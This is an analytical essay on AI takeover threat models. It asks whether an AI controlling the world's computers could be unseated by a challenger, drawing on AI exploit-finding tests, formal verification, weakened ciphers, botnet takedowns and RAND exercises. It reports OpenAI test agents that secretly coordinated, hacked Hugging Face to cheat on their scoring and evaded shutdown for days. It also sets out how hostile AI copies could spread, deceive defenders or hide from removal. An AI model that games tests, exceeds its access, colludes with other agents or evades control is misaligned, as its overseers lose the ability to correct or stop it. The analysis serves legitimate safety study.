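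Suppose again that each round of searching finds half of the remaining flaws, and that the challenger can run one round and the incumbent ten. The challenger finds 50 of the 100 flaws in the incumbent's program, but the incumbent has missed only about one in a thousand, so the challenger has roughly a 5 percent chance of finding a usable flaw. The incumbent finds nearly all the flaws in the challenger's program, and the challenger has fixed only half of them, so the incumbent can expect to find about 50 usable flaws.

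The incumbent's size is also a weakness, because it probably has more software to defend. If it runs ten different programs and divides its effort equally among them, each gets one round of searching. A challenger that concentrates on one of the ten again has about 25 usable flaws. The incumbent could avoid this by running a small amount of thoroughly searched code on all its machines, since a million copies of a program take no more effort to search than one. But then any flaw it missed would be on every machine.

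Garfinkel and Dafoe also consider what happens when attacker and defender tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case, both search in the same order, and an attacker that searches no harder than the defender never finds anything new. They found that this overlap favors the defender, and they expected it to be larger for highly optimized tools than for people working in their own ways. A challenger built much like the incumbent would therefore struggle to find flaws the incumbent had missed. A challenger with an unusual design might have different blind spots, which would help it more than searching a little harder.

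Some flaws may be too subtle for one side to recognize, however hard it looks. If the defender can't recognize three of the 100, a more capable attacker could still find all three. Tests of successive AI models suggest that such differences in ability matter. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how often two OpenAI models found and exploited zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14 percent of the easy challenges and 17 percent of the hard ones. The newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones. A company that had checked its products with the older model would have had reason to worry about the newer one. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

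An attacker smarter than the defender is more plausible in a takeover than in a later challenge, because the incumbent would have reached each level of capability first. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking. Today that lag gives defenders with early access to the best models some time to fix flaws before everyone else can find them. An incumbent with a one-year lead over its challenger would have a year to search its software with each new ability before the challenger acquired it. The challenger would have to overtake the incumbent at finding at least one kind of flaw.

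### New code and slow repairs

The software model has a single round and assumes that no new flaws appear. Real programs change all the time, and even a repair can introduce a flaw.

Suppose the incumbent's new code adds ten flaws a month, and the incumbent finds any given flaw ten times as fast as the challenger does. The challenger will then find one flaw in eleven before the incumbent does, or about 11 zero-days a year. If the incumbent is 100 times as fast, the challenger still gets about one a year. Each is useful only until the incumbent finds it too, so the challenger couldn't save them up for long.

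An incumbent could introduce fewer new flaws by changing its most important code as little as possible. For example, new factories could run the same programs as the old ones. If the incumbent were still improving its software, it would have to keep changing it, but less so as it approached technological maturity. It could also use machine-checked proofs to keep some kinds of flaw out of new code.

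Mozilla warns in a footnote that as AI writes more of the world's code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and flaws may become harder to find at least as fast as the ability to find them improves. It recommends keeping critical software simple enough for people to follow. An incumbent AI would not care whether people could follow its code, but it could also write programs too complex for it to check.

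The model also assumes, generously, that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice the defender also has to write a repair and install it on every machine. The delay can be dangerous because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, using Firefox, whose repairs appear in its public code before they reach users. They used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. For each of the six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, the model had up to 48 hours to build an attack, using only information available on the release date. It succeeded against all six. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer.

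Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in all, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. Firefox now releases updates weekly, which leaves plenty of time for such an attack. Knowing about the published repair wasn't enough against the latest versions, where GLM 5.3 also needed a separate, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. The researchers spent about as much on similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser, which failed, but they don't consider this strong evidence that a better model would fail too.

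An older flaw can still be useful to an attacker on systems that have not received the fix. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a version of GPT-6 Astra for security work in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that this model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and turned 948 of them (55 percent) into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same research tools.

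Patching would be much easier for an incumbent than for Mozilla. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to install and releasing them faster. An incumbent that owned all the machines could do both, and it wouldn't have to wait for millions of users to restart their browsers. It could still have trouble with old equipment that cannot accept updates, factories that cannot stop, and flaws in the chips, which it could remove only by replacing the hardware.

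Secrecy also offers only limited protection. Ament and colleagues note that AI is getting better at turning finished programs back into readable code, and that Anthropic has shown this kind of attack working on Windows, whose code is not public. A challenger that captured one updated machine and one outdated machine could compare them to see what had changed, then attack machines still waiting for the update. If it ran the same software itself, it could also copy the repair and benefit from the incumbent's much larger search for flaws.

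### Are the flaws finite?

All of these calculations assume a fixed number of flaws, all of which the defender could in principle find and fix. Firefox is the best public test of that assumption, because several AI models searched it for flaws one after another in 2026.

The first was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which searched Firefox's code for two weeks in January. It found 22 flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reports Claude Opus 4.6 Discovered 22 New Vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026). Fourteen were of high severity, nearly a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. An early version of the more capable Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, released in April.

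Mozilla was optimistic. It argued that attackers had long had an advantage because they could spend months of expert effort on finding one flaw that automated tools had missed, and that this advantage shrinks if AI can cheaply find everything an expert can. Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that people could find but Mythos Preview couldn't. It had also seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which it took as a sign that there is no hidden supply of flaws beyond human understanding. It noted that Firefox is built in modules so that people can reason about it, and concluded that its defects "are finite."

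Many of the 271 flaws appear to have been minor. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* points out that the official list for Firefox 150 credited only three of its more than 40 public entries to Claude.

Later searches turned up many serious flaws, which suggests that Mythos Preview had not found nearly everything. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model helped find 81 previously unknown flaws. According to Bot Mutiny, Mozilla rated all 81 as high severity, and the model also showed that 30 known flaws were worse than people had thought. By ThaiCERT's figures, Mozilla fixed a little over 70 high-severity flaws in all of 2025. Firefox 159, released in late October, had 167 security fixes, which TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026)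 credits to OpenAI's tools. That probably gives the tools slightly too much credit, since the release also fixed the flaw that Ament and colleagues had reported.

These results don't refute Mozilla's claim, because a finite program can't have infinitely many flaws, but they do count against the idea that one thorough search by a strong model finds nearly all of them. The later model may have recognized flaws that the earlier one couldn't, or searched for longer. Some of the flaws may also have been new, since Mozilla had six more months to add code.

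An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could run GPT-6 Cyber on the version of Firefox that Mythos Preview searched and see how many of the 271 flaws it found again. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. If the second search found 300 flaws and 200 of them were among the 271, that would suggest Mythos Preview had found about two thirds of roughly 400 flaws. The real total would probably be higher, because the two models would likely find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

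Firefox is also better protected than most software. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) notes that Mozilla has far more resources than many open-source projects, which often have small teams and few security specialists. A world that relied on such projects would be far from the bottom rows of the table.

### An attack on a whole network

An attacker can also get into a network through badly chosen settings, stolen passwords or excessive permissions, which the software model doesn't cover. AISI tests AI models on simulated company networks, where all three can matter.

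In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this network had stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier one, no deliberately planted weaknesses.

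| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

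The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup mistake gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. A watchful defender might have noticed something during 15 hours of activity and cut the attacker off. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what ordinary users could do with the models. That condition is reasonable for a contest between an incumbent and a challenger, since neither would be relying on the other's safeguards.

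The defenders were also people, and they had finished their work before the attack began. GPT-6.2 Astra did not get to search the network and repair it first. Zero Energy therefore shows what a strong AI can do to a network that people secured carefully, but it provides much less evidence about how that AI would do against a network that an equally strong AI had spent months securing. A useful follow-up would have one copy attack while another repaired whatever the first had exploited, and count the rounds until the attacks stopped working.

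### Before and after a takeover

The evidence is most worrying for the period in which a misaligned AI tries to take control. It would attack software that people wrote, on networks that people secured, where fixes arrive days or weeks late. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, and AISI thinks its own results support the rating. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The world's computers would be poorly prepared for a more capable successor with bad intentions.

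The winner would then control those computers and could start repairing them. It would know their weaknesses well, having just used some of them. It could also afford to test its defenses on a larger scale than any company could. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, a million simulated attacks would cost $168 million, which is very little for an incumbent with most of the world's output. So even if an AI took over because attack was easy, it might then make attack hard enough to keep control.

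This would take time. The incumbent would inherit power stations, factories and communications networks that run on decades of old code, and it would depend on them while it replaced them. Until it finished, an attack that had worked for the incumbent might also work for a challenger, especially one that had kept its knowledge of the old systems. Afterwards, the challenger would need to find some of the last few flaws in code that the incumbent, which is better at finding them, had already checked many times. The challenger's best chance would therefore be in the early months, while the incumbent was still running other people's software.

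## What can a mathematical proof of security guarantee?

A defender can't rule out remaining flaws by searching for them, however long it searches. Formal verification can rule out flaws, within limits, by producing a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification for every input it could receive. An incumbent with such proofs for its software would no longer have to find flaws in it before attackers do. But a proof covers only what the specification describes, and it holds only if the machine behaves as the proof assumes.

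### How the proof of seL4 works

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has full control of the hardware, so a flaw in it can compromise everything else on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, which does as little as possible and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines.

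The original paper, *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*, uses a tiny program to show why testing is not enough. Given two whole numbers x and y, the program divides x by y if x is smaller, and y by x otherwise. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, run every line without an error. But the program divides by zero if x is 0 and y is −1. A careful tester would think of zero here, but nobody can think of every such case in a program thousands of lines long.

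The developers first wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel does, without saying how. For example, it requires the kernel to choose any program that is ready to run, or to idle. A second specification adds the method, in which programs with higher priority go first and programs of equal priority take turns. The C code implements that method efficiently.

The proof shows that for every step the C code can take, the abstract specification allows a matching step. The team proved this first between the C code and the detailed specification, then between the detailed specification and the abstract one. The proof makes no assumptions about what the other programs on the computer do, so it holds even if an attacker wrote them.

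A program called Isabelle/HOL checked every logical step of the proof. Only a small part of the program does the checking, and that part rejects an invalid step no matter who wrote it.

The proof took about 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines. Nine of those person-years went into tools that others could reuse. The second stage uncovered 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of which had been caught by testing and other methods.

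According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a defect in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. In that time, people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* (Heiser, 2026) reports that the US military research agency DARPA invited hackers to take over an seL4-based drone in 2021, and none succeeded.

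### Does AI remove the cost barrier?

Verifying one small kernel took twenty person-years, which is too much effort for most software. By early 2026, AI could do part of this work. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a small model that proved 51.67 percent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27.06 percent, on a different set of 340 theorems. But people had already stated the 660 theorems and proved the supporting results, which the model received as input. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many proof steps but needed a person to manage the project.

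By October, AI agents were doing much more. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used them to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching operating systems.

| | seL4, original proof | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code the proof covers | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
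| Effort | About 20 person-years | 102 days, with AI agents |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Start-up and assembly code | Assumed correct | Proved correct |

The xv6 proof is about nine times as long per line of code as seL4's, but a program checks it, so no person has to read it. Updating the proof also took much less work. One change to less than 5 percent of seL4 had required about a person-year of new proof work, while an agent repaired the xv6 proofs within several hours each time the researchers changed the code. That speed would matter to an incumbent AI that was still improving its software.

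The researchers still did a lot of the work. They designed the main layers of the proof and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper. The proof doesn't show that the kernel will ever respond, or that one program can't read another's data.

The method may not extend easily to large systems because, according to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. An operating system of 20 million lines is about 3,000 times as large as xv6. If its specification were also 3,000 times as large, verifying it in one piece would take nine million times the effort. Splitting it into 3,000 independent pieces would reduce that to 3,000 times the effort. A thousand teams of agents working at the speed of the xv6 project could then finish in about ten months, and an incumbent could easily run that many. Heiser warns that assuming such a clean split is highly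 optimistic.

Companies are also verifying software they use. Lean (2026), the project behind a language for writing programs and proofs, describes verified privacy software at Amazon and work to verify Microsoft's main cryptographic library. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, report that AI provers completed proofs about production cryptographic code. Lean checks each proof, so a mistake by the AI can't make a false theorem pass.

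### What a proof leaves out

AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an attack on this version in which Claude ran more than 105 million automated tests. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere. A 156-byte file could crash the part that reads archives, which nobody had verified. The other bug was in the supporting code that every Lean program runs on.

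The specification can also be wrong or too weak. Kaashoek and Zeldovich thought they had a proof that xv6's files would survive a power failure, but the theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every reboot, so it was true but useless. An agent had recorded the problem in a long document that the researchers hadn't read in full, and they learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished. As Heiser notes, no proof can show that a specification has every property its authors expect, because those expectations are informal.

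Hardware is another gap in the guarantee. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists correctly working, untampered hardware among the proofs' assumptions, and two well-known hardware flaws show how much depends on this assumption.

Memory chips store data as electrical charge in tightly packed rows, and repeatedly reading one row can change the data in the rows beside it. This effect is called Rowhammer. In 2015, Google researchers used it to give an ordinary program full control of a Linux computer. The attack doesn't require a mistake in the kernel's code, and Heiser says seL4's guarantees would not hold against it.

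Spectre, which researchers disclosed in 2018, exploits the predictions that processors make to save time. Suppose a program checks that a requested position is inside a table before reading it. An attacker makes many valid requests, so the processor predicts that the check will pass and starts reading before the check finishes. The attacker then requests a position outside the table, where there is a secret. When the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the secret has already affected which data are in its fast memory. By timing later reads, the attacker can work out the secret, even though the program's code is correct.

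seL4's proof that secrets stay secret excludes timing for this reason. The power a chip draws also varies with the data it handles, so someone who can measure it may be able to recover a key.

An incumbent could reduce these risks by designing simpler chips and verifying the designs. It would still have to trust its factories to make what it designed, and it might depend for years on chips people made before the takeover. A proof can also start from a wrong description of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official formal model of the processor they used.

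A challenger that captured a machine could bypass its software by replacing its chips or reading its memory directly. Employees could also misuse their legitimate access, though an incumbent with few human workers would leave a challenger fewer people to bribe or deceive.

### Ciphers rest on unproved assumptions

A proof can show that a program computes a cipher correctly without showing that the cipher is hard to break. Public-key schemes let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, explains that for many of these schemes, an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently. How hard that problem is is still an open question.

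In October 2026, a famous assumption of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation with a machine-checked proof. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation*, on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), treated the refutation as the week's big news.

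The improvement is small. According to Aaronson (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. Since √log n is about 3.7 for a million variables and about 5.3 for a trillion, the exponent shrinks very slowly relative to n, though enough to refute the hypothesis.

The refutation does not by itself break any cipher in use. The hypothesis was about the hardest 3-SAT problems as they grow without limit, while a cipher has a fixed key length and needs randomly chosen keys to be hard to find. An attacker can translate the search for a key into a 3-SAT problem, but the translation adds many variables. If a cipher with a 128-bit key became a problem with 10,000 variables, the formula, taken literally, would give about 10^1,430 steps, while trying every key takes only about 3 × 10^38. A cipher can also remain secure despite a faster-than-exponential attack. Mathematicians have long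 had one against RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and users responded with longer keys.

The methods did spread to problems that ciphers depend on. kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak news item, describes an algorithm, published by researchers in Bochum in late October, that solves the problem behind elliptic-curve ciphers in less than exponential time. Smart's *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), much of it written by ChatGPT, derives a similar result for some relatives of the problems behind newer ciphers. The result depends on further assumptions, and the method would start to help only at astronomical problem sizes.

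A more serious warning came at the start of December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive systems to move faster to post-quantum ciphers, which are meant to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some ciphers in use, and a report that British officials saw no immediate threat. The discoveries remain secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they are related to the October result.

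Valsorda (2026) infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He thinks the two main post-quantum ciphers are fine. Hurst is less sure about the curves, because the NSA had recommended larger ones before.

An incumbent with most of the world's computing power would probably discover such weaknesses in ciphers first. It could then read the challenger's messages and decrypt old ones it had recorded, while replacing its own ciphers. A challenger would be safer using more than one kind of cipher and being ready to switch.

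A one-time pad would keep either side's messages secret against any amount of computing power. It combines each message with a random key of the same length, which the sender and receiver use only once. For an intercepted six-letter message, one key gives ATTACK and another gives RETIRE, and nothing in the message shows which key is right. Even an attacker that could try every key would learn only the length. However, the sender and receiver need a new secret key as long as everything they send. A challenger could carry keys between its sites on storage drives, but it would have to protect the couriers. The pad also doesn't protect the computers at each end, and detecting altered messages takes an additional method.

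### Could an AI prove that its actions are safe?

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that the only way to be confident of controlling very capable AI is to prove that it meets human requirements. Under its proposal, the AI must attach a proof of safety to each action it recommends, and a simple checker blocks actions without a valid proof, so nobody needs to understand the AI's reasoning. For example, an AI running a power station would have to prove that a command keeps the temperature below a limit. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make such proofs routine.

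Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules. Even with such rules, he argues, it would be very hard to get models and data accurate enough for strong guarantees about the real world. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other AI safety work. He also thinks building only verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

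The xv6 project is good evidence for Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction about the cost of proofs, but it is little evidence for or against Dickson's objection, because a kernel's job is much easier to specify than an action in the physical world. A power station's temperature is between the two in difficulty, because engineers have good models of it. An incumbent would have no such model for proving that a shipment isn't part of a challenger's plan.

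Even so, an incumbent could probably prove a lot about its own software, including its kernels, its cipher code, and the rules for which program may control which machine. It could also verify small control programs. Heiser describes LionsOS, a system built on seL4, in which most components have fewer than 500 lines of code. Because the kernel keeps the components apart, engineers can verify each one separately, and an attacker that takes over one can't automatically reach the others.

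A challenger could use the same methods, and might gain more from them. When both sides search for flaws, the side with more resources finds more, but a valid proof holds no matter how many resources the attacker has. seL4 and its proofs are public, so even a small challenger could start with a verified kernel. If proofs were easy to produce, they would therefore help a challenger survive attacks through software, but they would also make the incumbent harder to remove that way.

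The incumbent's decision-making would be the hardest part to prove secure. A learned system has no specification of the right decision in every situation, and some inputs may make it blunder. A verified checker could block a list of forbidden commands, such as shutting down every power station at once. It couldn't block a bad decision that used only permitted commands, and the incumbent would need to permit many commands to run most of the world. A challenger that deceived the incumbent into moving its defenses to the wrong place would not have to break any of the proofs.

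## How hard is it to remove an AI that has already spread?

Patches and proofs help keep an attacker out of a machine, but once a hostile AI is running copies of itself on many machines, its opponents have to find and delete the copies and stop them from coming back. Their best chance is before the AI has full control, while others still own most of the world's computers and may have capable AIs of their own.

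No AI has spread this way yet. The closest precedents are botnets, networks of computers infected with malicious software that lets its makers control them remotely.

### What survived the botnet takedowns

In November 2008, a worm called Conficker began infecting Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed only weeks earlier. *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study by the Rendon Group for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the response. Each infected computer looked for new instructions at 250 internet addresses a day, which the worm generated by a formula. A coalition of companies and researchers registered or blocked the addresses before the worm's author could use them. The author still updated nearly a million machines to a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. The coalition had less than three weeks to arrange blocking with more than 100 countries,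 and it largely succeeded. Nearly everyone interviewed for the study thought the coalition had kept the author from controlling the infected computers.

Cleaning the infected computers went much worse. *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011) reported that the worm was still on more than five million of them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million infected machines, although the attackers had abandoned the botnet. In the median country, the number of infections fell by 37 percent a year. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one. National clean-up campaigns in countries such as Germany and Australia had no detectable effect. According to The Register (2015), about 284,000 of the remaining infected machines also carried a second botnet's software.

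Cleaning a machine doesn't help for long if the same attack still works on it. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, noted reports that the Conficker worm had reinfected cleaned computers after a restart, and wrote a program to "vaccinate" them. In a simple model, each copy of a hostile program breaks into two new machines a day when nearly all machines are open to it, and defenders clean each infected machine after a day on average. As the program spreads, more of its attempts hit machines that already have it, so the infection levels off at half of all machines. It stays there however long the defenders keep cleaning at that rate. To wipe the program out, they would have to clean machines within half a day on average. If they also fixed the flaw on each machine they cleaned, the program would eventually run out of new targets, but an AI that can easily find new flaws could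 use another one to break in again.

In January 2021, police seized the servers behind Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malicious software, and began using them to send the infected computers an update that would delete Emotet on April 25. By November Emotet was back, spreading through machines that another botnet controlled. In late 2023, someone tried a similar update on Mozi, a botnet of internet-connected devices. More than two years later, infected devices were still spreading Mozi, though nobody was maintaining it.

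The takedowns worked to the extent that the infected machines needed outside orders. Copies of a capable AI could carry on without orders, and they would have no reason to accept an update that deleted them. Cutting off orders, which succeeded against Conficker, would therefore be of little use against an AI. Defenders would still need to clean the infected machines, which the Conficker campaign failed to do.

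An AI would be easier to find than the Conficker worm in one respect. Conficker could run unnoticed on an old office computer, but today's most capable models need powerful chips, most of which are in data centers. The chips' owners could check what is running on them. However, an inactive copy needs only storage space, and a person or program could start it later.

### Sending AI after AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organization RAND, considers how the United States could act alone and quickly against a dangerous AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer finds that setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground, or shutting down the internet, would do enormous harm to people and might well leave the AI running. He thinks specialized AI tools are more likely to work, though he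 calls them highly speculative.

One kind of tool is "digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up computing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the hostile AI. They would need to be good at breaking into computers and able to modify themselves as the AI tried to remove them.

Vermin would not have to be as intelligent as their target, because wasting a processor's time is much easier than running a large model on it. A small program might do a lot of damage if it could get onto the AI's machines and stay there. But taking half the AI's computing power would only slow it down, and a sufficiently capable AI might learn to remove the vermin faster than they could adapt. Vermeer also assumes that the AI hasn't already protected its machines against them.

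"Hunter/killer" AI would instead search for copies of the hostile AI and delete them. It would need the same skill at breaking in, the ability to beat an opponent that adapts, and a design that keeps it aligned with people or under their control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may conflict. A hunter that waits for human approval could lose to an AI that doesn't, but a fully independent one might be no safer than the AI it hunts.

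The hunter's main advantage would be computing power. It could have whole data centers to itself, while the hostile AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines and fight their defenses to keep it. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions on the hunter, if ability depends mostly on computing power. The extra computing power would help less if the hostile AI were much better at planning or finding flaws. The hunter would also have to enter machines that the hostile AI controlled, where the hostile AI could capture copies of the hunter, study them and look for ways to deceive them or take them over.

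Both tools would be dangerous to release. A program that breaks into computers around the world, copies itself and resists removal is much like the AI it is meant to destroy. Vermeer would ideally build a kill switch into the vermin, but he notes that the hostile AI might find the switch and use it. Self-modification could also defeat the switch. If one copy in a million had changed so that the switch no longer worked on it, pressing the switch would remove all its competitors and leave it free to spread. Even Mozi, which was far simpler, outlasted an attempt to dismantle it.

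Vermeer suggests combining methods, for example by releasing the AI tools first and then shutting down parts of the internet to stop surviving copies from spreading or coordinating. The tools would have to go first because they would travel over the same network. Even so, he concludes that existing technical tools probably wouldn't be reliable, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. But developers train AI on public discussion of how to counter such an AI, which Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) compare to handing an enemy one's war plans in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They recommend preparing specialist teams and resources in advance.

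### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best real example of people having to stop a large group of AI agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for the evaluation organization METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and intended the agents to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

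Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its AI-assisted monitoring. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards, which could not distinguish defenders from attackers, blocked the work. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

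Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. By then the attack had already shrunk, because a large share of the agents had stopped early on July 12, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. The company therefore never had to hold off all of the agents until they gave up.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. According to OpenAI, a security alert on June 27 led staff to the hacking test, but they advised that it could continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt the system the agents were using to exchange messages, which erased the messages. The people in charge of the response didn't understand why the messages mattered, though, and by July 8 the agents had created a new message board. Another alert on July 19 led to a fuller investigation, and the next day OpenAI connected its agents to the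 Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI could then end the episode because the models were running on its own computers. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family mainly responsible. On July 29 they found another version and shut that down too. OpenAI had missed it for six days, even though it was searching its own systems for its own models.

These agents were trying to get a better test score, which did not require them to survive the test. An AI trying to survive would have had more than three weeks between the first alert and the fuller response to copy itself elsewhere. OpenAI's off switch would not have worked on those copies.

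### Working out who is attacking

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, it didn't know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. Finding the connection took another three days, even though both companies were willing to share information. The Conficker coalition never identified the worm's author, and iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* lists this among the coalition's key failures.

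A delay of this kind could be disastrous if governments were involved. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise they ran four times with 11 to 14 people each time. The participants, who included current and former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. As the exercise begins, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it.

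The right response depended on who or what was behind the attack. If China had launched it, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI out of human control, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so if it had wrongly blamed China, it would have lost the partner it needed most.

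In the second part, a week later, the participants learned that AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. All four groups wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. The participants identified some steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centers and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

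The exercise is evidence about how officials might decide, but not about how fast an AI could spread, because the organizers chose that speed when they wrote the scenario. It probably also made it too easy to work out who was responsible. The participants received a clear answer after one week, whereas a capable AI might plant evidence against a rival government to keep its opponents from cooperating.

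### When the AI also controls the data centers

A challenger facing an entrenched incumbent would lack most of the advantages that defenders have at this earlier stage. The incumbent would be in OpenAI's position, able to see what was running on its machines and switch it off. It would also have the dedicated data centers that gave the hunter/killer AI its best chance. Digital vermin would have to break into machines that the incumbent could wipe and reinstall at any time.

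Conficker's long survival is also poor evidence that a challenger could hide on the incumbent's machines. The infected computers belonged to millions of people, many of whom never installed the fix, and Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers may not have thought the disabled botnet was worth cleaning up. An incumbent that owned all the machines and considered every hidden copy a threat could remove them much faster.

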